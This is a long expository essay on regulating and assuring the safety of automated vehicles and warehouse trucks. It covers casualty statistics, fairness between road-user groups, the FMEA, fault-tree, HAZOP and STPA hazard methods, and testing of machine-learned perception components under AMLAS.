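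The workshop researchers concluded that regulators may need to measure both behaviour and outcomes, which seems right. Good behaviour in tests is a reasonable condition for letting a new vehicle onto the road, because there can't be any casualty data for it yet. The government still has to find out whether that behaviour leads to fewer casualties, and the annual reports required by the Act are its main opportunity to do so.

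### When the total falls and one group loses

Even good casualty figures can mislead if they only give a total. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people over a given distance and machines kill 70 over the same distance:

| People killed | Human drivers | Machines | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 60 | 20 | −67% |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 50 | +25% |
| Total | 100 | 70 | −30% |

This could happen if the cars were excellent at avoiding other vehicles but slow to recognise pedestrians at night. Total deaths fall by 30%, so the cars satisfy the Act's second aim and the French railway rule. But ten more pedestrians die, and pedestrians may get no benefit in return.

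The rise in pedestrian deaths is also harder to detect than the fall in total deaths. If deaths are independent events, chance alone typically changes the difference between two counts by roughly the square root of their sum. For pedestrians that is √90, or about 9.5, so a rise of 10 could easily be chance. For the total it is √170, or about 13, so a fall of 30 is much more convincing. A regulator with one year of these figures would have fairly good evidence of the benefit but almost none of the harm.

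In the call for evidence, 85% of the 59 respondents to the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Some worried that sensors would miss children because of their height, or fail to recognise wheelchair users. Others pointed to face-recognition software that performs badly on people who aren't white. Several said there was little direct evidence about automated vehicles, and asked for incident data broken down by type of road user.

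The government responded with the sixth principle, that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The accompanying explanation sets a stricter standard, that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The cars in the table fail that standard, but a developer could argue that they meet the principle because a 25% rise in risk for pedestrians is proportionate to a 67% fall for occupants. The government should make clear in the final Statement which of the two it means.

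A strict rule that no group may be worse off would also do harm, because banning these cars would mean 30 more deaths in total. Supporters of the rule can answer that passengers choose to ride, while pedestrians never agreed to take on extra danger for them. A regulator may be able to avoid the choice by finding out where the pedestrians die. If most of these deaths are on unlit town streets, the regulator could keep the cars off those streets at night until the developer fixes the problem, and occupants would keep most of the benefit.

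The best-known real figures show no such transfer. Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which the Department for Transport cites, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. These results come from one company in American cities, and the department says other operators' results may differ. It treats Waymo's figures as a comparison with the average driver, so they aren't a direct answer to the question in the British Act.

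### The case for a stricter standard, and the cost of waiting

Many respondents to the call for evidence thought the "careful and competent" standard was too low. Some said it implied accepting the present number of deaths. Others expected the public to judge machines more harshly than it judges people, so that cars that only matched good drivers would lose support after the first bad crash.

Surveys support the point about the public. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey in which the consultancy DG Cities questioned a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. Only 3.7% would use an automated car that was slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver. This rose to 36.8% for an equally safe car, 56.5% for a slightly safer one and about three-quarters for a much safer one. In a second survey, support for widespread introduction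 almost doubled when respondents were told to expect 10% fewer deaths and serious injuries instead of no change.

However, few respondents knew how safe the roads are today. When DG Cities asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, the average guess was 11,402, far below the official figure of 29,711. Someone who underestimates the current danger this much may take "as safe as a good driver" as a promise of very few crashes.

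Acceptance can also rise without any change in the standard. In British trials reported by DG Cities, 68.3% of participants agreed beforehand that automated vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones, and 83.6% agreed afterwards. But in the consultancy's national survey, only 29.9% thought self-driving vehicles would be safer than traditional ones, so the trial participants were probably keener than most to begin with.

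The argument against a stricter standard is that people die while better machines are being developed. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, used a model to compare releasing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average American driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, often hundreds of thousands over several decades. The result depends heavily on whether the cars keep improving after release and whether people keep using them.

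The arguments about trust and delay can be combined in one calculation. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, and machines could take over half of their journeys. Machines that are 10% safer are ready now, and machines that are 50% safer will be ready in five years whether or not the first kind is released. Releasing the first kind now saves 50 lives a year, or 250 before the better machines arrive. But if an early scandal then keeps all such cars off the road for another five years, 250 people a year die whom the better machines would have saved, or 1,250 in total. Early release saves more lives on average only if the chance of that scandal is below 20%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, and the surveys measure attitudes, which may not predict what people or ministers would do after a death.

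The British government chose the lower standard, "careful and competent", partly because it expects a higher one to slow authorisation and add requirements beyond the international rules. It also says that nobody has defined a higher standard, but "careful and competent" has no precise definition either. How much a higher standard would delay authorisation depends on how safe the machines already are. If Waymo's American results carried over to Britain, a requirement to be twice as safe as the average driver would hardly slow Waymo down and would mainly hold back developers with less safe systems.

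## Finding the hazards, including those where nothing fails

An acceptance criterion covers only the hazards that somebody has found. If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody estimates its risk or builds a safeguard against it, and the total risk that the developer compares with the criterion does not include it.

A designer could find most hazards on the press by asking what would happen if each moving part went wrong. Engineers use four main methods for more complicated systems, and applying all four to one accident shows how they differ.

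In this accident, a picker is crouching at a bottom shelf in the warehouse, with their back to the aisle, when the driverless truck approaches at 1.5 m/s. The truck's laser scanner measures the distance to anything in the way, and a camera with a learned component labels each object as a person or as goods. For a person, the truck starts to stop from 2.5 m away. It steers around goods with 20 cm to spare. The camera labels the crouching picker as goods, so the truck drives on, and the picker leans back into it. (The details are invented, like the truck.)

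### Starting from the parts: FMEA

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start with the smallest parts and work upwards. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes five steps. Engineers divide the system into components, write down what each one does, list how it could fail and the causes and effects, score the risk, and choose countermeasures.

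The score, called the risk priority number, is the product of three ranks from 1 to 5: severity of the effect, likelihood of the failure, and difficulty of detection. Worn brake pads on the truck might get 5 × 2 × 2 = 20. A frequent bruise (2 × 5 × 2) also gets 20, so very different risks can have the same score. Scales also vary, and the one printed in Sulaman and colleagues' paper reverses normal practice by giving the top detection rank to faults that existing checks would almost certainly catch.

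An engineer using FMEA on the truck would find the worn pads, a loose camera cable, a dusty scanner window and a frozen computer. The hazard to the crouching picker is harder to find because no part has failed. Software versions of FMEA do allow for programs that run normally but give wrong results, so a careful engineer might write "camera labels object wrongly". But the procedure doesn't prompt the engineer to ask which objects, or in what posture. FMEA also examines causes one at a time, so the engineer is likely to miss a hazard that arises only from a combination, such as when the camera works in dim light or with a dirty lens but not with both.

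### Working back from the accident: fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile. They put the accident at the top and asked what could cause it, joining causes with "and" if all of them had to happen and with "or" if any one was enough. They then split each cause in the same way until they reached basic events.

The useful result is a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the accident. For the truck failing to stop, these might include:

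- the main brake and the emergency brake both fail
- the controller freezes, and so does the timer that should cut the power
- the camera labels the picker as goods.

The mislabelling can cause harm on its own because the truck has no other defence against it. Suppose each brake fails once in 1,000 stops, independently of the other, so that both fail together once in a million stops. If the camera mislabels one crouching picker in 1,000, that error is 1,000 times as likely as a double brake failure, and better brakes would hardly help.

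However, somebody had to think of mislabelling before it could go into the tree. The figure of one in 1,000 is also less informative than it would be for a brake, because the camera might almost never mislabel a picker in a yellow vest but almost always mislabel one in a brown jacket beside a stack of cartons.

### Asking with guidewords: HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for pipework. A team, usually of five or six people and a leader, takes each flow in the plant and combines it with guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse". The team asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For a machine that moves by itself, teams apply the guidewords to its functions or to the information it passes around.

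"Other than", applied to the truck's labels, prompts us to ask what else the camera might take a person for, which leads to the crouching picker. "Late" leads to a different version of the accident. If the right label arrives one second late, the truck has 1 m left instead of 2.5 m but needs 1.9 m to stop, so it hits the picker at about 1.3 m/s.

The team still has to interpret the guidewords, and Hawkins, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, finds little guidance on doing this for automated driving. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, offer a set of guidewords for perception, the part of a system that builds a picture of its surroundings. They single out perception because the decision-making software has to treat this picture as true, so a decision that is correct given the picture can still be dangerous if the picture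 is wrong enough.

They started from eleven standard guidewords, dropped "before" and "after", and added "intermittent". The warehouse examples here are new:

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant object | Picker not seen at all |
| More | Reports more objects than are relevant | Floor markings reported as obstacles |
| Less | Reports fewer objects than are relevant | Two of three pickers missed |
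| As well as | Reports something that is not there | Reflection in plastic wrap taken for a person |
| Part of | Misses something that is there, such as a partly hidden person | Picker's legs seen, but not the arm in the aisle |
| Other than / instead | Gives the wrong label | Crouching picker labelled as a carton |
| Reverse | Gets a direction or sign wrong | Picker backing into the aisle tracked as moving away |
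| Early | Identifies an object sooner than necessary | Truck stops for a picker 15 m away |
| Late | Identifies an object too late | Label arrives after one second |
| Intermittent | Loses the object or changes its label between images | Label flips between person and carton |

Some of the guidewords overlap, as Molloy and McDermid admit, and the list may get shorter with use.

Their main example is a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane. They apply the guidewords to each piece of information the car relies on, and consider the result on a motorway, a main road and a town street. Under the guideword "as well as", the car treats ground beside the road as part of the road, so it might drive onto the hard shoulder of a motorway or the pavement in town.

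Applying "less" to the curve ahead gives a more subtle hazard. A car at speed *v* on a bend of radius *r* has a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*, which UN rules limit to 3 m/s² for this kind of steering. At 25 m/s, the tightest bend within the limit has a radius of about 208 m. If the camera measures a 150 m bend as 208 m, the car doesn't slow down, and must either exceed the limit, at 4.2 m/s², or leave its lane.

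Molloy and McDermid also use the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, which is "late". Before that, it had repeatedly changed its classification of her, which is "intermittent". Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so at one point it predicted that she would travel along the road when she was crossing it. An analyst who knew only that the classification might change could have thought this harmless, so the team needs someone who knows what the software is designed to do after each change.

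Molloy and McDermid chose their guidewords partly by studying known failures, so it isn't surprising that the words fit those failures. They have not compared teams that use the new list with teams that don't. They point out that these problems keep turning up in vehicles on the road, in answer to the objection that competent designers would catch such obvious problems anyway.

### Looking at control: STPA

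Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Engineers first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then diagram which people and components control which others, showing the commands each controller sends and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe and what could cause that.

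The truck's controller can give the command "stop" unsafely in four ways:

- It doesn't give the command, because it believes the picker is a carton.
- It gives the command when stopping is dangerous, such as halfway through a turn with a tall load that could topple onto the picker.
- It gives the command too late.
- It cancels the command too soon, because the label changes back to "goods" after the truck has stopped.

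The drawing also includes the warehouse's ordering software, which sends both trucks and pickers to their jobs. The software may send a truck down an aisle a few seconds after sending a picker to a bottom shelf there. Each order is sensible by itself, so an engineer who studies only the truck will never see the conflict. The drawing shows both the conflict and a cheap remedy, which is to keep trucks out of that aisle until the picker has finished.

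*Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) describes a real case from a nuclear plant in which the speed control of a steam-driven emergency pump misbehaved although no component had failed. In a blind test, analysts using STPA identified the problem, which was that a badly timed signal could lead the controller to open the steam valve further when the turbine was already running too fast. This is good evidence that the method can reveal such problems, but it is one case, chosen by someone who helps develop STPA. The analysts' worksheet also lists many other possible causes, from a failed sensor to a corrupted signal, so an engineer reading it before the pump misbehaved would still have had to pick out the right one.

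STPA also has gaps. Hawkins says its last step, finding the causes, relies heavily on the engineers' knowledge of the field. In the warehouse, STPA would lead a team to ask why the controller might treat the picker as a carton, but the team would need to know how the camera behaves to find out that brown jackets are the problem. The method also has no step for ranking hazards. Molloy and McDermid favour it for a whole vehicle but prefer guidewords for perception, where the main concern is information.

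### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", has terms for this missing knowledge. A functional insufficiency is a limit in the system, and a triggering condition is whatever in a scenario exposes that limit and sets off the dangerous behaviour.

In the warehouse, the functional insufficiency is that the camera recognises crouching people badly. The triggering condition is a picker crouching with their back to the truck, perhaps in brown, beside some cartons. If either is absent, the truck stops.

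The insufficiency may be in the specification or in the performance. Suppose a camera doesn't recognise crouching adults. If the developer specified only standing adults, the camera meets its specification, but the specification is wrong. If the developer specified crouching adults too, the camera's performance is inadequate. More training might fix the performance, but a wrong specification would cause the same problem in the next version unless someone rewrote it.

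Triggering conditions, such as low sun, a partly hidden body or a reflective floor, can also occur together. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The standard therefore sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or the operating domain, and search for the unknown ones by analysis and testing.

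A regulator can write a triggering condition directly into a permit. A regulator who knows only that a truck's camera sometimes mislabels people can do little except permit the truck or ban it. If the regulator also knows that this happens when people crouch at bottom shelves, the permit can keep trucks out of aisles where somebody is working at that height.

The standard is less help with finding triggering conditions. In *A novel risk assessment process*, Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues (2021) criticize its early edition for covering particular functions of a car rather than the whole vehicle, and for describing no specific method for identifying hazards. Molloy and McDermid doubt whether the emerging practices can cope with growing complexity. In practice, a team would write down triggering conditions while using guidewords or STPA.

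### Which method is best?

Leveson (2013) claims in *STPA Primer* that STPA finds all the causes that the other methods find, and more, which is the strongest claim made for any of the methods. Several researchers have tested methods side by side.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart apply three safety analysis methods to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. Each of the three groups of seven used every method once, each time on a different system, and wrote down the safety requirements it found.

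| Average per analysis | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Time taken | 116 min | 94 min | 88 min |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is the most thorough method but the least efficient, because it took longest. Measured by results per hour, however, their figures show it was the most efficient. An hour of STPA produced about 23% of the requirements, compared with 21% for FMEA and 16% for fault trees.

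The shares of requirements add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods was counted twice. The shares therefore measure the relative size of each list, not how complete it was. There were also only three lists for each method, each written by a group of students with little experience of safety analysis.

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a car's collision-avoidance system and got a much closer result. One author found 21 hazards with FMEA, and another found 22 with STPA. Together they had 30 different hazards. By the paper's matching table, 11 of the 22 STPA hazards had no equivalent in the FMEA, and eight of the FMEA hazards had none in the STPA. (A diagram in the same paper gives nine and eight, apparently because two broad STPA hazards each match two narrower ones.)

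The eight are a problem for Leveson's claim. Two of them concern failures when switching between automatic and manual braking, and the analyst gave both the highest severity. Supporters of STPA could reply that a better analyst would have found the eight with STPA too. That is possible. The study's main weakness is that only one person used each method, so we can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience, while the STPA analyst had five years in research.

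Different methods may count different things. Hawkins describes a US government study of automated lane centring in which engineers applied seven HAZOP guidewords to 24 functions and listed 113 hazardous malfunctions. With STPA, they listed over 1,000 causal factors. A malfunction can have many causes, so the larger count does not by itself show that STPA worked better.

Other comparisons rely on judgement. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) applies the four methods to automatic emergency braking, assesses how suitable each is for autonomous vehicles, and discusses combining them. Researchers who compared six approaches for nuclear plants told the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, that no single one was sufficient. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for the Finnish research centre VTT, reports that STPA has sometimes revealed faults that engineers using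 the older methods had missed.

Together these studies are fair evidence that STPA adds something to FMEA and fault trees, particularly for software and interactions. They don't show which method is best at preventing harm, because they count hazards without checking which ones matter. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards that would each kill one person every 10,000 years on average, and another finds a single hazard that would kill one person every 100 years. The second team's list is worth more, because it covers 0.01 expected deaths a year and the first team's covers 0.004. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare each method's list with what later went wrong, as Thomas did for a single event.

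Until then, the truck's developer could sensibly use STPA for the whole warehouse, guidewords for the camera and scanner, and FMEA and fault trees for the brakes and other hardware. An official has little reason to insist on one method, but should ask why a developer used only FMEA on a system that steers itself.

### When several machines interact

Machines that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, because it arises from the interaction between parts and not from any one part. An example in Kaloudi and Li's *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* is London's Millennium Footbridge, which had to close after its designers failed to anticipate the sideways forces from people walking on it.

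Suppose the warehouse buys ten trucks, and each one gives way to any truck on its right. If four trucks reach a crossing at the same moment, each waits for the one on its right and none moves. Other trucks then take the same detour, filling an aisle where pickers are working and blocking a fire exit, even though every truck has followed its rules.

Ten trucks make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so nobody can study each combination by hand. Engineers can look for feedback, where one truck's response makes the next truck's problem worse. They can also ask what happens if every truck does the same thing at once, as trucks with the same software often will. Simulating the whole fleet can reveal patterns the engineers didn't think to look for.

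Kaloudi and Li tried four methods on an imagined swarm of drones. In their scenario, an attacker feeds false sensor data to some of the drones, the swarm misjudges its own state, and the drones receive unsafe commands. Kaloudi and Li judge that a version of STPA extended to security handles feedback and interactions well but can't express uncertainty. The extended version of FMEA considers only one component at a time. They rate Bayesian networks, which link events by probability, as good for uncertainty but poor for interactions. They conclude that the field may need a new method, though their judgement is based on one hypothetical case.

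### Attackers

Suppose low sun confuses the camera for 2% of the working day and a picker is crouching in the truck's path for 1% of it. If the two are unrelated, they coincide 0.02% of the time, or about six seconds in an eight-hour shift. That low probability limits the risk of an accident but not of an attack, because an attacker who knows about the weakness can wait for those six seconds or confuse the camera with a lamp.

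The absence of past attacks is also weak evidence that such a truck is secure, because it may be that nobody has yet worked out how to attack one. Once someone publishes a method, every truck with the same software is exposed the same day.

Scoring methods based on likelihood can rank attacks at the bottom of the list of hazards. In Sulaman and colleagues' FMEA, the hazard of an attacker impersonating a measuring device has the highest severity but the lowest likelihood. It scores 15, compared with 80 for a failure to switch between automatic and manual braking.

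Bolbot and colleagues assessed accidents and attacks together in a study of an autonomous barge for inland waterways. For each phase of a voyage and each function of the barge, they asked about safety, security and cybersecurity in turn. They considered possible attackers, including criminals, competitors, states and hostile insiders, and added guidewords such as "hijack", "falsify", "switch off" and "use ship as weapon".

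One of their hazards is that the barge collides with a ship it hasn't noticed. The cause might be an equipment fault on the other ship, a crew that has deliberately switched off its identification signal, or interference with that signal. A safety team and a security team working separately could each have found some of these causes. Working together, they can also look for a safeguard against all of them, such as a sensor that doesn't depend on the other ship's signal.

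The barge team still ranked attacks partly by frequency, using the average of several experts' opinions. They treated disagreement among the experts as a measure of uncertainty, which is reasonable for a worn engine but less so for an attack, since experts can agree and all be wrong about what a criminal will try next year. For attacks, it is more useful to rank by what access the attacker needs, what they could make the machine do, and how many machines they could affect at once. The answers can change overnight, so developers should revisit them whenever someone publishes a new weakness. (Software agents add a further one, because an attacker can hide instructions in the text they read.)

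### How complete is the list?

In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, a review of 92 papers, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues consider it obvious that nobody can identify every failure scenario, and they advise concentrating on the most hazardous and most probable ones. That is good advice for the scenarios developers have identified, but it doesn't help with a serious one they haven't. They can still estimate roughly how much they have missed.

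One way to estimate how many hazards have been missed is to have two teams work independently and compare their lists. The more the lists overlap, the fewer hazards probably remain. The estimated total is the number of hazards on one list multiplied by the number on the other, divided by the number on both. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

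In the collision-avoidance study, for example, the STPA list has 22 hazards and the FMEA list has 19, counting matched hazards once. Eleven are on both lists, so the estimated total is 22 × 19 / 11 = 38. The analysts found 30 between them, so about eight are missing.

The true number of hazards is probably higher than the estimate. The formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Teams with the same background also tend to miss the same hazards. Neither analyst found any hazard from human error, although the system relies on warning a driver. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that this is because the system involves little human input. For the warehouse, it would be better if one team included a picker and a night cleaner.

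Incidents from similar systems provide another check on the hazard list. The developer or an assessor collects them without showing them to the team writing the list, then counts how many the finished list covers. If it misses 3 out of 20, the best estimate is that it misses 15% of such incidents, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Incident records also omit anything that nobody noticed or reported.

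During a trial, engineers can track how often new hazards appear. Suppose the truck has made 200 unplanned stops, and ten of the causes have occurred exactly once. By a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next stop has an unrecorded cause is about 10/200, or 5%. At 40 stops a day, the team should expect about two new causes a day at first. If the developer reports none during that period, its engineers may have stopped looking for them.

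The estimate applies only to the conditions of the trial. Moving the truck to a cold store or updating its software can introduce new causes, so the count should start again. The estimate also doesn't measure how severe the unrecorded causes are. The rate at which workshops find new hazards is even less reliable, because it also falls when people get tired. If a new method or participant produces another batch of hazards, the earlier decline was a poor sign that the list was complete.

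Before granting a permit, a regulator can ask for the overlap between the hazards found by independent teams, the incidents used to check those findings, and a dated record of new hazards. If new serious hazards are still appearing every week, the regulator has good grounds to allow only a small, closely supervised trial.

### Signs of a poor analysis

A long table can look thorough and still be wrong. In the appendix to Molloy and McDermid's paper, the table for emergency braking lists braking too early as the result of overestimating the distance to the vehicle ahead, but a car that made this error would brake too late. The entry for underestimating the distance is also reversed. The same two entries are correct in the rows above, for relative speed, so they may have been copied from there. The mistake doesn't undermine the method, but in a real assessment it would make a potential collision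 look like an annoyance for the driver. An official can catch errors like this by working through a few rows before looking at the answers.

Readers can spot other signs without much technical knowledge. If every cause is a broken part, the team has not considered functional insufficiencies. If the entries would suit any vehicle in any place, the team probably copied them from an earlier project. It is also suspicious if many scores fall just below the level that requires action, or if the usual remedy is to rely on the operator to notice the problem.

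A developer who finished the hazard analysis three months after the design has probably documented the design instead of questioning it. The record should show that the analysis changed something, such as a speed limit, a sensor or a rule about where trucks may go. It should also list the hazards the team considered and rejected, with reasons, because a later incident may show that one of the reasons was wrong.

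An inspector with only an hour could pick one accident, such as the one involving the crouching picker, and ask the developer to show where the analysis covers it, what triggers it and what prevents it. If the developer points to a line that reads "sensor failure", the team has looked only for broken parts.

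## Testing components that were trained and not programmed

Once the hazard analysis has identified the crouching picker, the truck's developer has to find out how often the camera system misidentifies crouching people. An engineer could start checking ordinary software by reading its code. But the learned component that labels the camera's images is a neural network, which multiplies and adds millions of numbers called weights. The code for this arithmetic is short and may have no errors. The network's behaviour depends on the weights, which a training program adjusted until the network's answers matched a large set of labelled images. A reviewer cannot inspect the weights and find one that represents "crouching".

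Testing against requirements also provides less evidence about a trained network than about an ordinary program. If a program has the rule "refuse any load over 1,000 kg", tests at 999 kg and 1,001 kg are good evidence about all other loads, because the same line of code handles them. A network has no such line, so a correct answer for one crouching picker is weak evidence about the next. Engineers also normally check that their tests have exercised every part of a program. A single image exercises nearly all of a network's code, so that check is almost worthless for a network.

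Engineers therefore judge the component by its measured performance and by the data used to develop it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage procedure for this: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the procedure for an imagined stop-sign detector. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS independently to SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator, and published the whole safety case so that outsiders can check the numbers.

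### From a tolerable risk to a test score

In the scoping stage, the team decides what the component must do for the whole machine to be safe. Paterson and colleagues start with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They consider how many signs the car will meet, how many video frames it will have of each, and how much room it needs to stop. They conclude that the detector must find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. In each frame, the detector must have a less than 1% chance of reporting a sign that isn't there.

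At ten frames a second, the 1% limit allows up to 360 false reports an hour. The car is safe only if the software that controls the brakes waits for the same result in several frames, so an assessor has to check the trained component and the braking software together.

The requirements stage turns these demands into something machine-learning engineers can measure. For the stop signs, the requirement is a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are real, and how well the boxes it draws fit the signs. A detector might reach 0.90 by drawing excellent boxes while missing too many signs, so the team also has to show that any detector with that score meets the original demands. Scores like this can also give very different mistakes the same weight. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading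 a 40 mph sign as 70 is far worse than reading it as 30.

SMIRK's first performance requirement is 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres. Borg and colleagues took the figure from an illustrative example in the York guidance, then confirmed by testing that SMIRK could meet it. The test results are evidence that 93% is achievable, but they don't establish that it is safe. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among the method's open questions. An official should ask for the calculation that derives the threshold from the tolerable risk, and should be suspicious if there isn't one.

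SMIRK's specification has the same kind of gap as one that covers only standing pickers. It requires the system to recognise people only when they are upright, so SMIRK could pass every test and still fail to brake for someone who has collapsed.

### Requirements for the data

A network learns what a person looks like from its training images, so the images do much of the work of a specification. AMLAS asks for data with four properties, which Paterson and colleagues illustrate with the stop-sign detector:

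| Property | Requirement | Problem in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so some signs don't apply |
| Completeness | Images cover every viable combination of the listed conditions | Too few show heavy rain |
| Accuracy | Each labelled box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | People draw the boxes by hand and make mistakes |
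| Balance | Each sign in the Highway Code has equally many images | Speed limits are common, and some wildlife warnings are rare |

Completeness is the most demanding of the four. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view. That gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, although some, such as strong glare in the dark, may be impossible.

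The other properties can cause problems even in data from experts. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. In another example, three retinal specialists first labelled images by majority vote and later settled their disagreements by adjudication. With the second set of labels, the same model had 30% fewer errors.

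The team divides its data into three sets. Developers use the first to train the network and the second to compare candidate versions, which may differ in how they trade missed objects against false alarms. They must not have access to the third, the verification data, because if they keep adjusting the network until it passes a particular test, the test result gradually stops predicting how well the network will perform on new images.

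### What an average hides

Suppose the truck's camera misses 0.1% of the people it meets. In 100,000 encounters, it misses 100 people. Now suppose that 1% of those people are carrying a large carton, and the camera misses 8% of them:

| | Encounters | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a carton | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Everyone else | 99,000 | 20 | 0.02% |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% |

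The overall result looks excellent, but the component is about 400 times as likely to miss someone with a carton as to miss anyone else. Adding test images of people without cartons would make the average more certain but leave this problem hidden.

The remedy is to set a separate limit for each group identified as a concern in the hazard analysis, and to collect enough examples of each. Even if the camera misses nobody, the team needs about 3,000 independent encounters with people carrying cartons to be 95% confident that the miss rate for them is below 0.1%. A random sample would need 300,000 encounters to include that many, so it takes far less testing to ask some pickers to carry cartons. The team can't then quote the raw average from this test as the everyday miss rate, because people carrying cartons are overrepresented.

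Borg and colleagues broke down their results and found that accuracy was consistent except where something partly hid the pedestrian. Their figures also show that the miss rate varied with distance. Within 80 metres, the network missed the pedestrian in 173 of about 101,500 images, or 0.17%. All 173 misses were within 50 metres, where the car has less room to stop. The miss rate in that range was 0.30%, still well below the 7% that the requirement allowed.

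### Conditions that were missing from training

Verification data should be harder than the conditions of everyday use. Paterson and colleagues recommend combinations of conditions that have caused problems for human drivers or earlier systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The data should also include the triggering conditions from the hazard analysis.

Teams cannot test every combination of conditions, so they look for a smaller set that covers them reasonably well. SMIRK's test scenarios vary six factors, including the pedestrian's appearance, direction and speed, which gives 2,430 combinations. Borg and colleagues reduced these to 25 by pairwise testing, in which each pair of values from different factors should occur together at least once. This method can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

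They report complete pairwise coverage, but their published list of scenarios is incomplete. Six appearances and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one pair. The list covers 21 pairs and has just one scenario in which a person walks straight towards the car. Some pairs may be missing because they seldom lead to a collision. Even so, an assessor could find the gap by counting the pairs by hand, and it is worth doing this whenever a developer claims full coverage.

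Robustness tests measure how much an image can change before the network's output changes. Engineers can add artificial fog to a picture in small steps until the detector fails. For some networks they can also prove that no change smaller than a chosen size ε will alter the label. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5. Someone still has to work out how many metres of visibility that level corresponds to. The proof also applies only to variations on the images tested, and the methods can't yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

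Another kind of test uses objects that were not in the network's training data. SMIRK's developers put simple shapes such as cones and spheres in front of the car, and the network mistook many of them for people, producing 444 false detections within 80 metres. The developers then added an out-of-distribution detector, which is designed to recognise images unlike the training data. They used an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It rebuilds an image well only if the image resembles the training data, so a poor copy suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

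The autoencoder reduced false detections from 444 to 13. It removed all the simple shapes, and the remaining 13 were real pedestrians with badly fitting boxes. But misses rose from 173 to 193, because the autoencoder also rejected some images of people. The test showed that it could tell simulated people from simulated cones, which is much easier than telling a person from a shop-window dummy.

Finally, the network installed in the machine may differ slightly from the one that passed the tests, because engineers often store the weights less precisely to fit the network on a small computer. In the deployment stage, they have to repeat the tests on the hardware that the machine will use.

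### Why video frames are not separate trials

Suppose a neural network misses a person in one camera frame out of ten. Successive frames show the same person in the same jacket and the same light, so whatever caused the first miss is probably still there in the next frame. The chance of missing the person in ten frames running is therefore probably much higher than the one in 10 billion it would be if each frame were an independent trial.

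The stop-sign requirement doesn't separate harmless misses from dangerous ones. A detector that finds signs in 95% of frames might miss each sign in 5% of the frames showing it, which is harmless. It might instead miss one sign in 20 in every frame, and then the car drives through the junction without stopping. Paterson and colleagues rightly say that a car has several chances to see each sign, but their example doesn't address how likely a detector that misses a sign once is to miss it again.

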